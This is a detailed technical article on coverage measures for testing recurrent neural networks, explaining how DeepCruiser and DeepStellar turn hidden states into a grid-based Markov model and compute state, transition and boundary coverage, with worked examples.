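# Abstract-state and transition coverage for recurrent neural networks

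## Recurrent networks, hidden states and test coverage

Abstract-state and transition coverage is a family of measures of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a recurrent neural network, which suits sequential input such as speech and text. The network keeps a vector of numbers as its memory and updates it at every step of the input. The measures sort these vectors into a finite number of groups and give the share of groups, and of moves between groups, that the tests reach. They are based on older ways of testing programs and state machines, and researchers first applied them to a speech recogniser in 2018. Transformers, which have no such step-by-step memory, have since replaced recurrent networks in most language work, but recurrent networks are still used where computing power is limited or answers must come in real time.

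### The network and its hidden state

A feed-forward network, such as one that labels photographs, takes in its whole input at once and passes it through a fixed stack of layers. A recurrent network takes the input a piece at a time and applies the same function at each step. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, write the function as

$$(s_{i+1}, y_i) = f(s_i, x_i), \qquad s_0 = \mathbf{0}$$

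where $x_i$ is the piece of input at step $i$, $y_i$ is the output at that step, and $s_i$ is the hidden state, the vector that the network carries from one step to the next. It starts as a vector of zeros. The weights inside $f$ come from training, and they stay the same at every step and for every input.

To transcribe a recording of someone saying "this book is about science", software cuts the recording into short slices and turns each slice into a list of numbers that describe its sound. The function $f$ takes the first slice and the zero vector, and returns scores for the possible letters and a new hidden state. It then takes the second slice and that new hidden state, and so on to the end. When $f$ reaches "science", the hidden state already depends on "this book is about", so the same sound can have a different effect after a different beginning.

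The sequence of hidden states that one input produces is its trace. In *DeepStellar*, a 2019 follow-up, Du, Xie and colleagues plotted the traces of two recordings that begin with the same four words, one ending in "science" and the other in "literature". The plots differ clearly in their later parts, as one would expect.

Most recurrent networks used in practice are more complex than the formula, because simple ones are hard to train on long inputs. The training signal tends to fade or blow up as it passes back through many steps. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) addresses this with gates, which are learned controls on what enters, stays in and leaves the memory. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simplified LSTM with fewer parameters. Both still carry a state vector from step to step, so the formula and the notion of a trace apply to them unchanged.

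### Coverage in ordinary software

Nobody can run a program on every possible input, so testers need a rule, called a test adequacy criterion, for judging a finite set of tests. Goodenough and Gerhart set out the idea in 1975 with a strict standard. They defined a thorough test as one "whose successful execution implies no errors in a tested program", as quoted in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021). The criteria in common use guarantee much less. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) explains that testers use these criteria to score a test suite, decide when to stop testing, and choose which tests to add.

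The most common coverage criteria apply to code. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they produce. Suppose a ticketing program contains the rule "if the passenger is over 65, halve the fare", with no else branch. A single test with a passenger aged 70 executes every statement, giving 100% statement coverage, but only 50% branch coverage because the condition is never false.

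Coverage is worth measuring because a test can reveal a fault only if it executes the faulty code. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) lists execution as the first condition for revealing a fault. Execution is not enough, however, since a test can run faulty code and still produce the right answer. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) therefore says that low coverage indicates inadequate testing, but that very high coverage guarantees little. An intermediate score is also hard to interpret. If tests reach 80% of a program, the other 20% may be code they missed or code that no input can reach, as *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) describes.

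In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected faulty programs written by language models and built test suites that reached as much coverage as a large pool of tests allowed. Suites built for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults on average, and suites built for branch coverage triggered 38.9%. A fault counted as triggered if at least one test made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. The tests' own checks flagged only about 1–2% of the faults, mostly because language models had also written those checks and got the expected answers wrong. Coverage would look better on a typical mix of bugs, since Hamidi and colleagues discarded the easy faults and kept only the hardest one for each task. The distinction between triggering a fault and noticing it also applies directly to neural networks,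 where noticing is often the harder part.

### Coverage of states and transitions

In model-based testing, the tester starts from a finite-state model, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. State coverage is the share of the model's states that the tests visit, and transition coverage is the share of moves between states that they take. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) calls transition coverage a popular way to select tests when the model is too large for exhaustive methods. The technique is old, but the *Certified Tester Advanced Level Syllabus* (2025) from ISTQB, which certifies software testers, still has a section on state transition testing.

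*A Semantic Framework for Test Coverage*, by Brandán Briones, Brinksma and Stoelinga, uses a toy MP3 player as an example. The player has two states, idle and about to play, and three transitions. Pressing play moves it from idle to about to play, pressing play again leaves it there, and it returns to idle when the song sounds. A test that presses play once and waits for the song visits both states, for 100% state coverage, but takes only two of the three transitions, for 67% transition coverage. The test omits the second press of play, which state coverage alone does not reveal.

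The example also shows that a coverage figure always depends on how the model is drawn, a weakness that Brandán Briones and colleagues make their main complaint. If someone models the same player with two idle states, one for before the first song and one for after, the model has three states and four transitions. The same test takes two of the four, so its transition coverage drops from 67% to 50%, although neither the player's behavior nor the test has changed.

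This matters more for a recurrent network, because nobody has drawn a model of it. The network does have hidden states, but in the version of Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser that Du and colleagues tested in 2018, each one was a vector of 2,048 numbers. Two recordings will hardly ever produce exactly the same vector, so counting the visited vectors would amount to little more than counting steps of input. Someone has to decide which vectors are close enough to count as one state, and the coverage figure depends on that decision.

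### Neuron coverage, and why unrolling fits it badly

The first coverage measure for neural networks was neuron coverage, which does not use states. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *DeepXplore* and defined it as the share of a network's neurons that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. They observed that code coverage is nearly useless for a network because its behaviour lies in its learned weights. For most of the systems they tried, a single random input executed 100% of the code but gave neuron coverage below 10%.

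Pei and colleagues defined neuron coverage with feed-forward networks in mind. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three driving networks, one of them recurrent, and extended the definition to the recurrent one by unrolling it. Unrolling makes one copy of the network for each step of the input and chains the copies together, so that the hidden state from one copy feeds the next. The result looks like a deep feed-forward network with one layer per step, or several if the original had several. Tian and colleagues counted each neuron in each copy as a separate neuron.

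There are two main objections to measuring neuron coverage on an unrolled recurrent network. The first is that the number of layers depends on the length of the input. A recurrent layer of 128 units counts as 6,400 neurons when the input has 50 steps and as 10,240 when it has 80. The denominator of the coverage fraction therefore changes from one test to the next, so it is unclear what the coverage of a whole suite would mean. Du and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 and added a second, that unrolling ignores the internal states as such. Neuron coverage counts neurons individually and does not record which state followed which.

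The 2019 paper's second objection is that a layer of an unrolled recurrent network is only a position in time, so it has no fixed role across inputs. The layers of a feed-forward network do have fixed roles, with early layers of an image classifier detecting edges and later ones whole objects. In a recurrent speech recognizer, layer 40 may fall in the middle of "book" for a slow speaker and in "science" for a quick one, so an activated neuron there means something different in each case. Very long inputs also make the unrolled network too big to handle easily.

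Both objections seem right for speech. They are weaker for a network that reads images of a fixed size one row at a time, because the number of layers is fixed and layer 10 always corresponds to the same row. But information about which state followed which is still lost, and that is perhaps the better reason for wanting a different measure.

### Recognising a wrong answer

Coverage measures which of the network's states and transitions the tests have exercised, but a tester also needs to know whether the output was right. For a speech recogniser, a person could transcribe every recording, but this is slow and expensive. Testers therefore often use a metamorphic transformation, a change to the input that should leave the right answer unchanged. For example, turning up the volume of a recording or adding a little background noise should not alter the words in it. If the recogniser transcribed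 the original correctly, any change in the words it transcribes from the altered version is an error, which testers can detect without transcribing the recording again. Tian and colleagues applied the same idea to driving images, where adding rain to the picture should leave the car's steering much the same.

The recogniser should be expected to transcribe the altered audio correctly only if the change is mild. If the volume drops so low that no listener could make out the words, a wrong transcript is little evidence of a defect. Du and colleagues therefore limit each transformation to keep the speech recognisable to humans, though they describe this as a best effort and not a guarantee.

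An adversarial sample is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong but a person notices no difference. The attacker usually computes which change will do the most harm, and in speech may aim for a particular wrong transcript, such as a spoken command. *DeepStellar* uses the term in two ways. Some of its samples came from dedicated attack tools. In the part on generating tests, however, Du and colleagues call any altered input an adversarial sample if the network predicts it incorrectly, even if nobody designed the alteration to fool it. The adversarial samples counted in that part are therefore failed metamorphic tests.

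Transcripts can be wrong by degrees, so work on speech also needs a scale. The usual one is the word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted in the transcript, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct text. If the recogniser turns "this book is about science" into "this book is about silence", it has substituted one word out of five, so the WER is 20%. If it produces "this book is a bout of science", it has substituted "a" for "about" and inserted two more words, so the WER is 60%, although this version sounds closer to what the speaker said. WER does not account for similarity in sound or meaning. The DeepSpeech version that Du and colleagues tested in 2018 had a WER of 11% on a standard set of clean recordings. They counted a test as failed when the word or character error rate exceeded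 a set threshold, so the number of failures in such an experiment depends partly on the threshold chosen.

### DeepCruiser and DeepStellar

*DeepCruiser* appeared in December 2018 and *DeepStellar* in August 2019, at a software engineering conference in Tallinn. Xiaoning Du, Xiaofei Xie, Yi Li, Lei Ma, Jianjun Zhao and Yang Liu wrote both papers. Each paper replaces the hidden states with a finite model and defines five coverage measures on it, though the two sets of measures differ slightly. The *DeepCruiser* experiments used one speech recogniser, while the *DeepStellar* experiments used two, along with two small networks that classify handwritten digits. *DeepStellar* also added a method for detecting adversarial samples as they arrive.

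In 2018 Du and colleagues called their measures the first designed specially for recurrent networks, but by 2019 they had softened the claim to "among the first". *DeepCover* (2024), a paper on testing recurrent networks, summarises the 2019 set in its review of earlier coverage criteria.

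## Turning hidden states into a finite model

*DeepCruiser* and *DeepStellar* both build a finite model from a trained network without changing the network. *DeepStellar* (2019) runs training data through the network and records the hidden states. It then compresses each state to a few numbers, divides the space of those numbers into cells, and counts the moves from cell to cell. These cells and moves form the model on which testers measure coverage.

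### Profiling

Profiling means running training inputs through the trained network and recording one trace per audio clip or image. Du and colleagues use training data because they expect it to best reflect what the network has learned. They sometimes write of states visited "during training", but they record the traces after training, when the weights are fixed.

Both speech recognisers in the 2019 experiments were releases of DeepSpeech. Du and colleagues trained the two digit classifiers themselves on MNIST, a standard image collection.

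| Network | Type | Numbers in the hidden state | Trainable parameters | Profiling data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | Bidirectional LSTM | 4,096 | 122,740,765 | 193,284 Common Voice recordings |
| DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | LSTM | 2,048 | 47,228,957 | 193,284 Common Voice recordings |
| MNIST-LSTM | LSTM | 128 | 81,674 | 60,000 training images |
| MNIST-GRU | GRU | 128 | 61,578 | 60,000 training images |

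Each digit network almost certainly reads a 28-by-28 image as 28 rows, because its parameter count exactly matches that of 128 units that read 28 numbers at a time and feed a ten-way output. Profiling it on 60,000 images therefore yields 60,000 × 28, or 1.68 million, hidden states. Speech yields far more, even though Du and colleagues had limited computing power in 2018 and profiled DeepSpeech 0.3.0 on only a random 20% of its training data. They collected about 90 billion numbers, which at 2,048 per state is roughly 44 million hidden states, or 720 gigabytes.

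The profiling data determines which hidden states the finite model treats as seen. DeepSpeech 0.3.0 was trained on Common Voice, the LibriSpeech audiobooks, and two sets of telephone conversations, Fisher and Switchboard. The 2019 profile used only Common Voice. If telephone speech regularly takes the network to a hidden state that Common Voice never reaches, the finite model treats that state as unseen, even though the training data covered it.

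### Which vector is the state?

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step. The cell state $c$ is its longer-term memory, and the network computes the output vector $h$ from $c$ through a gate. *DeepStellar* refers only to "the state vector", and a short companion paper about the software, *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network* by Du, Xie and colleagues, doesn't specify which vector this is either. It can't be $c$ and $h$ joined together, since that would give 256 numbers for MNIST-LSTM and the table lists 128. My best guess is $h$ for the digit networks, because the Keras library, on which DeepStellar runs, returns $h$ when a user asks an LSTM layer for its full sequence.

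The choice matters because $h$ is only part of the network's memory. Two steps can have the same $h$ but different $c$, and the network may then behave differently after each. A GRU has a single state vector, so it doesn't require this choice.

DeepSpeech 0.1.1 raises a different difficulty because it uses a bidirectional LSTM, in which one network reads the recording forwards and another reads it backwards. The software normally joins their two vectors at each step. The recorded vectors have 4,096 numbers, twice 2,048, which is consistent with this. Half of each vector then depends on later sound in the recording, so the formula $(s_{i+1}, y_i) = f(s_i, x_i)$ does not describe the joined vector. One can still sort these vectors into cells and count the moves between them, but a move from step 5 to step 6 no longer corresponds to one update of the network. Du and colleagues do not discuss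 this.

### Principal component analysis

A grid over the raw hidden states would be too large to use. Even with two intervals for each of 2,048 numbers, it would have $2^{2048}$ cells, a number with 617 digits. Du and colleagues therefore first compress each state with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for describing long vectors with fewer numbers.

Suppose that two of the numbers in the hidden state nearly always rise and fall together. If someone plots one against the other, the points lie close to a slanting line, and a point's position along the line gives almost everything about both numbers. PCA looks for such lines in all dimensions at once. The first principal component is the direction along which the recorded states vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping the first $k$ components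 turns a hidden state $s$ into

$$z = W^{\top}(s - \bar{s})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average recorded state, the $k$ columns of $W$ are the chosen directions, and $z$ is a list of $k$ numbers. In 2019 Du and colleagues tried $k$ = 2, 3 and 6. For the speech networks they worked out the directions from a random 20% of the state vectors, and for the digit networks they used all of them.

PCA maps two states that differ only in the discarded directions to the same point. This is harmless if those directions hold mostly noise, but PCA ranks directions by how much the states vary along them, not by their effect on the output. A direction with little variation could still determine whether the recogniser outputs "b" or "p".

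People who use PCA usually report how much of the total variance the kept components explain. Neither *DeepStellar* nor the companion paper does. If the states varied equally in all 2,048 directions, three components would explain about 0.15% of the variance. The real share is almost certainly much higher, because the hidden states of trained networks tend to vary mainly in a limited number of directions, but it could be 30% or 90%, which would mean very different models.

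### Cutting the space into cells

For each of the $k$ components, Du and colleagues take the lowest and highest values among the profiled states and cut the range between them into $m$ equal intervals. Interval $i$ on component $d$ is

$$e_i^d = \left[\, lb_d + i\,\frac{ub_d - lb_d}{m},\;\; lb_d + (i+1)\,\frac{ub_d - lb_d}{m} \,\right], \qquad 0 \le i < m$$

where $lb_d$ and $ub_d$ are the lowest and highest values. If a component runs from −6 to 6 and $m$ is 3, each interval is 4 wide, and the cuts fall at −2 and 2.

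Together the intervals divide the space into $m^k$ cells. Each cell is an abstract state, and all hidden states inside it count as the same. If two components both run from −6 to 6, the compressed state (−3.1, 0.4) lies in interval 0 of the first component and interval 1 of the second, so its abstract state is (0,1). The pair $(k, m)$ is the model's configuration. A (3, 10) configuration has 1,000 cells, though the training data will usually leave some empty.

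Equal intervals take little computation, and placing a new state requires only one subtraction and one division per component, but they are sensitive to outliers. Suppose nearly all values of a component lie between −2 and 2, but a single noisy recording reaches 10. With $m$ = 3, the first interval runs from −2 to 2 and holds almost everything, while the other two serve only to cover that one recording. A test can also take the network below the lowest or above the highest profiled value, where the grid has no cell. Du and colleagues note that the numbering of cells can continue past the edges, which matters for the boundary measure.

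### Moves and their probabilities

An abstract transition exists from one cell to another if at least one recorded step started in the first and ended in the second. The two cells may be the same, since a hidden state often changes too little in one step to leave its cell.

The last stage gives each transition a probability. Du and colleagues divide the number of recorded moves from cell $\hat{s}$ to cell $\hat{s}'$ by the number of all recorded moves out of $\hat{s}$:

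$$\Pr(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') = \frac{|\{(s, s') : s \in \hat{s},\; s' \in \hat{s}'\}|}{|\{(s, \cdot) : s \in \hat{s}\}|}$$

With these probabilities, the model becomes a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), a finite set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next. The probabilities out of each state must add up to 1.

An invented example shows the whole calculation. Take $k$ = 2 and $m$ = 3, so that the grid has nine cells, and suppose that profiling consists of three short inputs with these traces:

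- Trace A: (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (2,1)
- Trace B: (0,0), (1,0), (1,0), (1,1)
- Trace C: (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,2)

The traces begin with the first updated state. They omit the initial zero vector because it is the same for every input and would only add a cell that every test visits.

The three traces visit six of the nine cells and leave (0,2), (2,0) and (2,2) empty. They contain nine moves, but traces A and B both go from (0,0) to (1,0) and from (1,0) to (1,1), so only seven are distinct. The move counts determine the probabilities.

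| From | Recorded moves out | Probability of each next cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 3 | (1,0): 2/3; (0,1): 1/3 |
| (1,0) | 3 | (1,1): 2/3; (1,0): 1/3 |
| (0,1) | 1 | (1,1): 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | (2,1): 1/2; (1,2): 1/2 |
| (2,1) | 0 | none |
| (1,2) | 0 | none |

Trace A ends in (2,1) and trace C in (1,2), and no trace leaves either cell. Their outgoing transition probabilities would be zero divided by zero, so the table is not strictly a Markov chain. Trace B ends in (1,1), but the other two traces pass through that cell, so it has a row. The illustration in *DeepStellar* has the same gap, since a trace enters one cell that no trace leaves. The usual fix is to let such a cell lead back to itself with probability 1, or to add an "end" state.

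The probability of 1 from (0,1) to (1,1) comes from a single recorded move, which is too little evidence to conclude that (0,1) always leads to (1,1). A finer grid spreads the same moves over more cells, so more of its rows depend on only a few moves.

### The older grid of Omlin and Giles

Du and colleagues credit the equal-interval grid to *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996), which refers to earlier work from 1992. Omlin and Giles wanted to extract rules from networks, not test them. They trained small networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s according to a hidden rule, such as "no three 0s in a row", and then tried to recover the rule from the network as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and, from each state, one next state for each symbol.

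They divided the output of each of the $N$ state neurons into $q$ equal intervals, which gives $q^N$ cells, or 6,561 for eight neurons and three intervals. Their networks were small enough not to need PCA. They also did not need to measure the lowest and highest values, because each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 by design.

The two methods differ mainly in how they find transitions between cells. Omlin and Giles started from the network's initial state, fed it each possible symbol, and noted which cell it reached. They repeated this from each new cell and stopped following a path when it returned to a cell they had already found. They used the first vector to reach a cell to represent all the others in it. This works with an alphabet of two symbols, but a slice of speech can take endlessly many forms, so Du and colleagues instead recorded the transitions that occur in the training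 data.

Omlin and Giles could also use the automaton to choose the fineness of the grid. Like the network, it accepts or rejects strings, so they could look for the smallest $q$ whose automaton agreed with the training examples. DeepStellar's model produces no transcripts or digit labels to compare with the right answers, so $k$ and $m$ need some other justification.

A textbook page, *State-space partition methods* (2002), describes a later variation by Blair and Pollack, who ran the network from the centre of each cell instead of from the vectors it had reached. They used this to judge whether the network behaved like a finite-state machine before extracting one. Du and colleagues report no comparable check on their models.

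### DeepCruiser's version with inputs

The moves in Omlin and Giles's automaton depend on the input symbol, whereas those in DeepStellar's chain do not. The 2018 model was closer to the older one in this respect. There Du and colleagues sorted the inputs into groups as well, "in the same way as the states", and gave each cell a separate set of probabilities for each group of inputs:

$$\Pr{}_{\hat{x}}(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') = \frac{|\{(s, s', x) : s \in \hat{s},\; x \in \hat{x},\; s' \in \hat{s}'\}|}{|\{(s, x) : s \in \hat{s},\; x \in \hat{x}\}|}$$

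They called the result a Markov decision process, in which a choice made at each state sets the probabilities of which state comes next. The choice is often an agent's action, but here it is the next piece of input.

The two papers illustrate their models with the same three traces. One cell in the drawing has four recorded moves, each with a different destination, including one back to the cell itself. In the 2019 version, each move has probability 1/4. In the 2018 version, two of the moves happen under one kind of input and two under another, so each has probability 1/2 given its input.

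The same can happen in the invented example. Suppose that at (0,0) the network reads a loud slice in traces A and B and a quiet one in trace C. DeepStellar's chain leaves out the input, so it gives probability 2/3 to (1,0) and 1/3 to (0,1). Including the input removes this apparent randomness, because a loud slice then leads to (1,0) and a quiet slice to (0,1), each with probability 1.

The drawback of this extra information is that each cell's recorded moves must be divided among several groups of inputs, many of which will have few or none. The 2018 experiments measured only basic state coverage, so they did not use the input side of the model. The 2019 version of the model has no inputs. The companion paper lists adding them to the transitions as future work, along with a way to group inputs from a continuous space, which suggests that Du and colleagues did not regard the 2018 treatment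 as finished.

### What over-approximation means here

In both papers, Du and colleagues claim that the abstract model over-approximates the observed traces. The term comes from program analysis, where an over-approximation is a model that includes everything a system can do and perhaps some things it cannot. Such a model is useful for proofs because if no path in it leads to a crash, the program cannot crash.

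The claim is correct for the observed traces. Every training trace is a path through the model, but the model also contains paths that join the beginning of one trace to the end of another. In the invented example, the path (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (1,2) starts like trace A and ends like trace C. No training input followed this path, but its probability under the chain is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9.

Starting from (0,0), the model allows six paths of four cells. Three are the training traces. The other three are combinations that never occurred, and together they receive 25/54 of the probability, about 46%.

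Untried inputs may or may not produce them. Traces A and C both pass through (1,1), but at different points inside the cell. The network's next step depends on the exact hidden state, so an input that takes it from C's point to (1,2) may take it to a different cell from A's point.

The model does not over-approximate the network itself. A new recording can reach an empty cell or make a transition absent from the training recordings, and the model has no path for either. So the presence or absence of a path in the model does not show whether the network can follow it. The companion paper mentions checking critical properties on the abstract model as another goal for future work. Any guarantee from such a check would apply only to the model unless a separate argument connected it to the network.

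Basic state and basic transition coverage largely avoid this problem because they count only single cells and single moves that some training input produced. Everything in their denominators is therefore reachable, whereas an ordinary program can contain statements that no input reaches. Boundary coverage lacks this advantage because it counts empty cells that may be unreachable.

### Does a Markov chain fit?

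In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A recurrent network seems to fit this description if the recorded vector is its full memory, because the next hidden state then depends only on the current one and the next input.

The chain records only which cell the network is in. A cell groups together hidden states with different histories, and the route into it may indicate where in the cell the network is. In the invented example, the trace that reaches (1,1) from (0,1) goes on to (1,2), and the only trace that reaches it from (1,0) and continues goes to (2,1). The chain gives both continuations a probability of 1/2 whatever came before. Two traces are too few to prove anything, but the same pattern over thousands of recordings would mean that the chain was discarding useful information.

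Speech input adds to the problem because each slice depends strongly on the slices before it, and a coarse cell may not preserve enough of the past to predict what comes next.

The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions to take. According to *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), simplified states may not have the Markov property even when the full states do. The paper gives sufficient conditions for preserving it. PCA and equal intervals are not designed to meet such conditions, so whether a given grid comes close to preserving the property has to be tested.

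An easy way to test whether the next cell depends only on the current one is to count how often each cell leads to each next cell, then count again separately for each preceding cell, and see whether the proportions differ by more than chance would explain. Du and colleagues report no such test for their four networks.

A poor fit would make any calculation that multiplies probabilities along a path, such as the 2/9 above, less reliable, but it would have little effect on the coverage measures. Basic state coverage, boundary coverage and basic transition coverage need only the lists of cells and moves. Of the five measures in the 2019 paper, only weighted transition coverage uses the probabilities, by default as weights for single moves. Used this way, 2/3 is the share of recorded moves out of (0,0) that went to (1,0), whether or not the network behaves like a Markov chain.

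## The coverage measures and how each is computed

To score a test, DeepStellar's software runs it through the network and assigns each hidden state to a cell, using the principal components and interval bounds from profiling. The test then becomes a walk over the finite model, as the software's *tool demo* page describes. Each measure compares the cells that tests visit, or the moves between them, with those from profiling. Du and colleagues defined five measures in a 2018 paper and five in a 2019 paper. Three appear in both, so there are seven in all.

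The invented example from the last section is small enough to score by hand. Suppose a suite of two tests produces these traces:

- Test 1: (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (1,1)
- Test 2: (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (2,1)

The table shows how many of the twelve hidden states from profiling fell in each cell of the grid. An asterisk marks the cells that the tests visit.

| Interval on second component | First component: 0 | First component: 1 | First component: 2 |
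| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3* | 1* |
| 0 | 3* | 3* | 0* |

### Seen cells and corner cases

The network's states fell in six of the nine cells during profiling. Du and colleagues call these six the major function region and everything else the corner-case region. They want tests in the first to check the behaviour that the network learned, and tests in the second to look for faults in states that the training data never reached.

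The terms "major function region" and "corner-case region" come from work on feed-forward networks. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) ran training data through a network and recorded the lowest and highest output of each neuron. A neuron's major function region is the range between these two values, and its corner-case region is everything outside that range. An input takes the whole network into a corner case if it pushes even one neuron's output out of its range.

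Ma and colleagues defined separate coverage measures for outputs inside and outside each neuron's range. Inside the range, they divided each neuron's outputs into equal sections and calculated the share of sections that the tests reach. Outside it, neuron boundary coverage is the share of outer regions that the tests reach, where each neuron has one region below its range and one above. For LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons, the 10,000 standard MNIST test images reached 39.7% of the inner sections when each neuron had 10,000 of them, and 9.1% of the outer regions.

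The split between the major function region and corner cases works differently for grid cells than for neurons. Ma and colleagues look at each neuron separately, so a new combination of familiar values still lies in the major function region. A grid cell is a combination of values, so it can be a corner case even when each value is familiar. In the example, profiling reached interval 2 on the first component, in cell (2,1), and interval 0 on the second, in cells (0,0) and (1,0), but never both at once, so cell (2,0) is a corner case. This seems an improvement, since an unusual combination of ordinary values could well cause trouble.

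The split is also coarser because it counts a test state anywhere inside a seen cell as familiar, even if the state is far from every training state.

### Basic state coverage

Basic state coverage (BSCov) is the share of seen cells that the tests also visit:

$$\text{BSCov}(T, M) = \frac{|\hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M|}{|\hat{S}_M|}$$

Here $M$ is the finite model, $T$ is the set of tests, $\hat{S}_M$ is the set of cells seen in profiling, and $\hat{S}_T$ is the set of cells that the tests visit. The two example tests visit four of the six cells in $\hat{S}_M$, namely (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (2,1), so BSCov is 4/6, or 67%. They also visit (2,0), which does not count because it is not in $\hat{S}_M$.

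A tester can use BSCov to see which learned states the suite has missed. The example suite misses (0,1) and (1,2), which occur only in training trace C, so the tester might look for more inputs that resemble C.

The measure gives the same score to two tests that visit the same cells in different orders. It also does not depend on how often a cell is visited. A cell that held one hidden state during profiling counts as much as one that held a million, and a test covers either by visiting it once.

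### Weighted state coverage

Weighted state coverage (WSCov), which Du and colleagues added in 2019, gives each cell a weight $w$:

$$\text{WSCov}(T, M) = \frac{\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M} w(\hat{s})}{\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{S}_M} w(\hat{s})}, \qquad w(\hat{s}) = \frac{|\{s : s \in \hat{s}\}|}{|S|}$$

A cell's default weight is the share of all distinct profiled hidden states that lie in the cell. If every cell has the same weight, WSCov equals BSCov.

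If the twelve hidden states in the example all differ, the four seen cells that the tests visit hold 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10 of them, so WSCov is 10/12, or 83%. This is higher than BSCov because the two missed cells hold only one state each.

The word "distinct" in the definition matters for the digit networks. Most MNIST images begin with several blank rows, and every trace starts from the same zero vector, so thousands of images share the same first few hidden states. Counting every repeat would weight a few cells heavily for behaviour that almost any image triggers.

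WSCov suits a tester who cares most about the states the network is usually in. Its drawback is that it rises quickly and then changes little. In a 2019 experiment, 100 test images covered only 54.59% of MNIST-LSTM's seen cells at configuration (3,10), but WSCov was already 96.44%. The 287 cells those images missed held less than 4% of the profiled states, so covering all of them would add less than four points to WSCov.

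### Inverted weights in the published tables

Du and colleagues therefore also tried WSCov′, which inverts the weights so that rarely visited cells count for more. The scores in *DeepStellar* are surprisingly low. For example, a suite that covered 97.78% of MNIST-LSTM's cells got only 9.97% on WSCov′. Nearly full coverage shouldn't give a score that low, even though the missed cells are probably mostly rare ones, which weigh more.

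The sizes of the models suggest the cause. In each row below, the ratio of a suite's WSCov′ to its BSCov equals the number of seen cells divided by the number of seen transitions.

| Network at (3,10) | Seen cells ÷ seen transitions | WSCov′ ÷ BSCov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-LSTM | 632 ÷ 6,186 = 0.102 | 9.97 ÷ 97.78 = 0.102 |
| MNIST-GRU | 606 ÷ 9,973 = 0.061 | 5.82 ÷ 95.87 = 0.061 |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 595 ÷ 13,643 = 0.044 | 3.0 ÷ 67.9 = 0.044 |

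This would happen if the calculation added up weights for cells but divided by a total for transitions. Such an error is only an inference from arithmetic on the figures published by Du and colleagues, who do not report one.

The fit is closer if "inverting" means replacing $w$ with $1 - w$. The 100 images above visited 345 cells of MNIST-LSTM. The ordinary weights of these cells add up to 0.9644, so their inverted weights add up to 345 − 0.9644, or about 344. Dividing by the 6,186 transitions gives 5.56%, the published score. The same calculation matches all ten WSCov′ scores to two decimal places for the digit networks in the paper's test-generation experiment. Dividing instead by the total inverted weight of the seen cells, 632 − 1 = 631, would have given 54.5% for the 100 images.

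If this is right, the highest possible WSCov′ for MNIST-LSTM at (3,10) is 10.2%, so 9.97% is close to the maximum. The maximum for MNIST-GRU is 6.1%, so WSCov′ is not a valid way to compare the two networks. Percentage increases within one model are still valid because the wrong denominator cancels out. Du and colleagues rely mainly on those increases to judge each measure's sensitivity. In the companion paper on the software, they reprint the test-generation table without the WSCov′ row.

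Even with the right denominator, $1 - w$ would do little to favour rare cells. The average weight across 632 cells is about 0.0016, so nearly every inverted weight is close to 1 and WSCov′ nearly equals BSCov (54.5% against 54.59%). Weighting by $1/w$ would favour rare cells much more. In the invented example, each cell with three states would get weight 4 and each cell with one state would get weight 12. The tests would score 24/48, or 50%, compared with 63% under $1 - w$ and 67% on BSCov.

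### Boundary coverage

The three measures so far ignore (2,0), which the tests reached and profiling did not. To give credit for such cells, both papers define the distance between two cells as the number of grid steps from one to the other, moving along one component at a time:

$$\text{Dist}(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') = \sum_{d=1}^{k} |I^d(\hat{s}) - I^d(\hat{s}')|$$

where $I^d(\hat{s})$ is the cell's interval number on component $d$. This is the Manhattan distance, named after a city where one walks along the streets and not through the buildings. From (1,1) to (2,1) is one step, and from (1,1) to (2,2) is two, since a diagonal move needs a step on each component.

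Let $\hat{S}_{M^c}(i)$ be the set of unseen cells whose nearest seen cell is exactly $i$ steps away. The $n$-step state boundary coverage ($n$-SBCov) is the share of unseen cells within $n$ steps that the tests visit:

$$n\text{-SBCov}(T, M) = \frac{\left|\hat{S}_T \cap \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \hat{S}_{M^c}(i)\right|}{\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \hat{S}_{M^c}(i)\right|}$$

The 2018 paper writes $k$ for $n$, although $k$ already stands for the number of principal components.

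In the example, the unseen cells inside the grid are (0,2), (2,0) and (2,2), each one step from a seen cell. The tests visit one of them, (2,0), so 1-SBCov is 1/3. If the numbering of cells continues past the edges of the grid, six more cells lie one step from a seen cell: (−1,0), (−1,1), (0,−1), (1,−1), (3,1) and (1,3). Counting these as well lowers 1-SBCov to 1/9.

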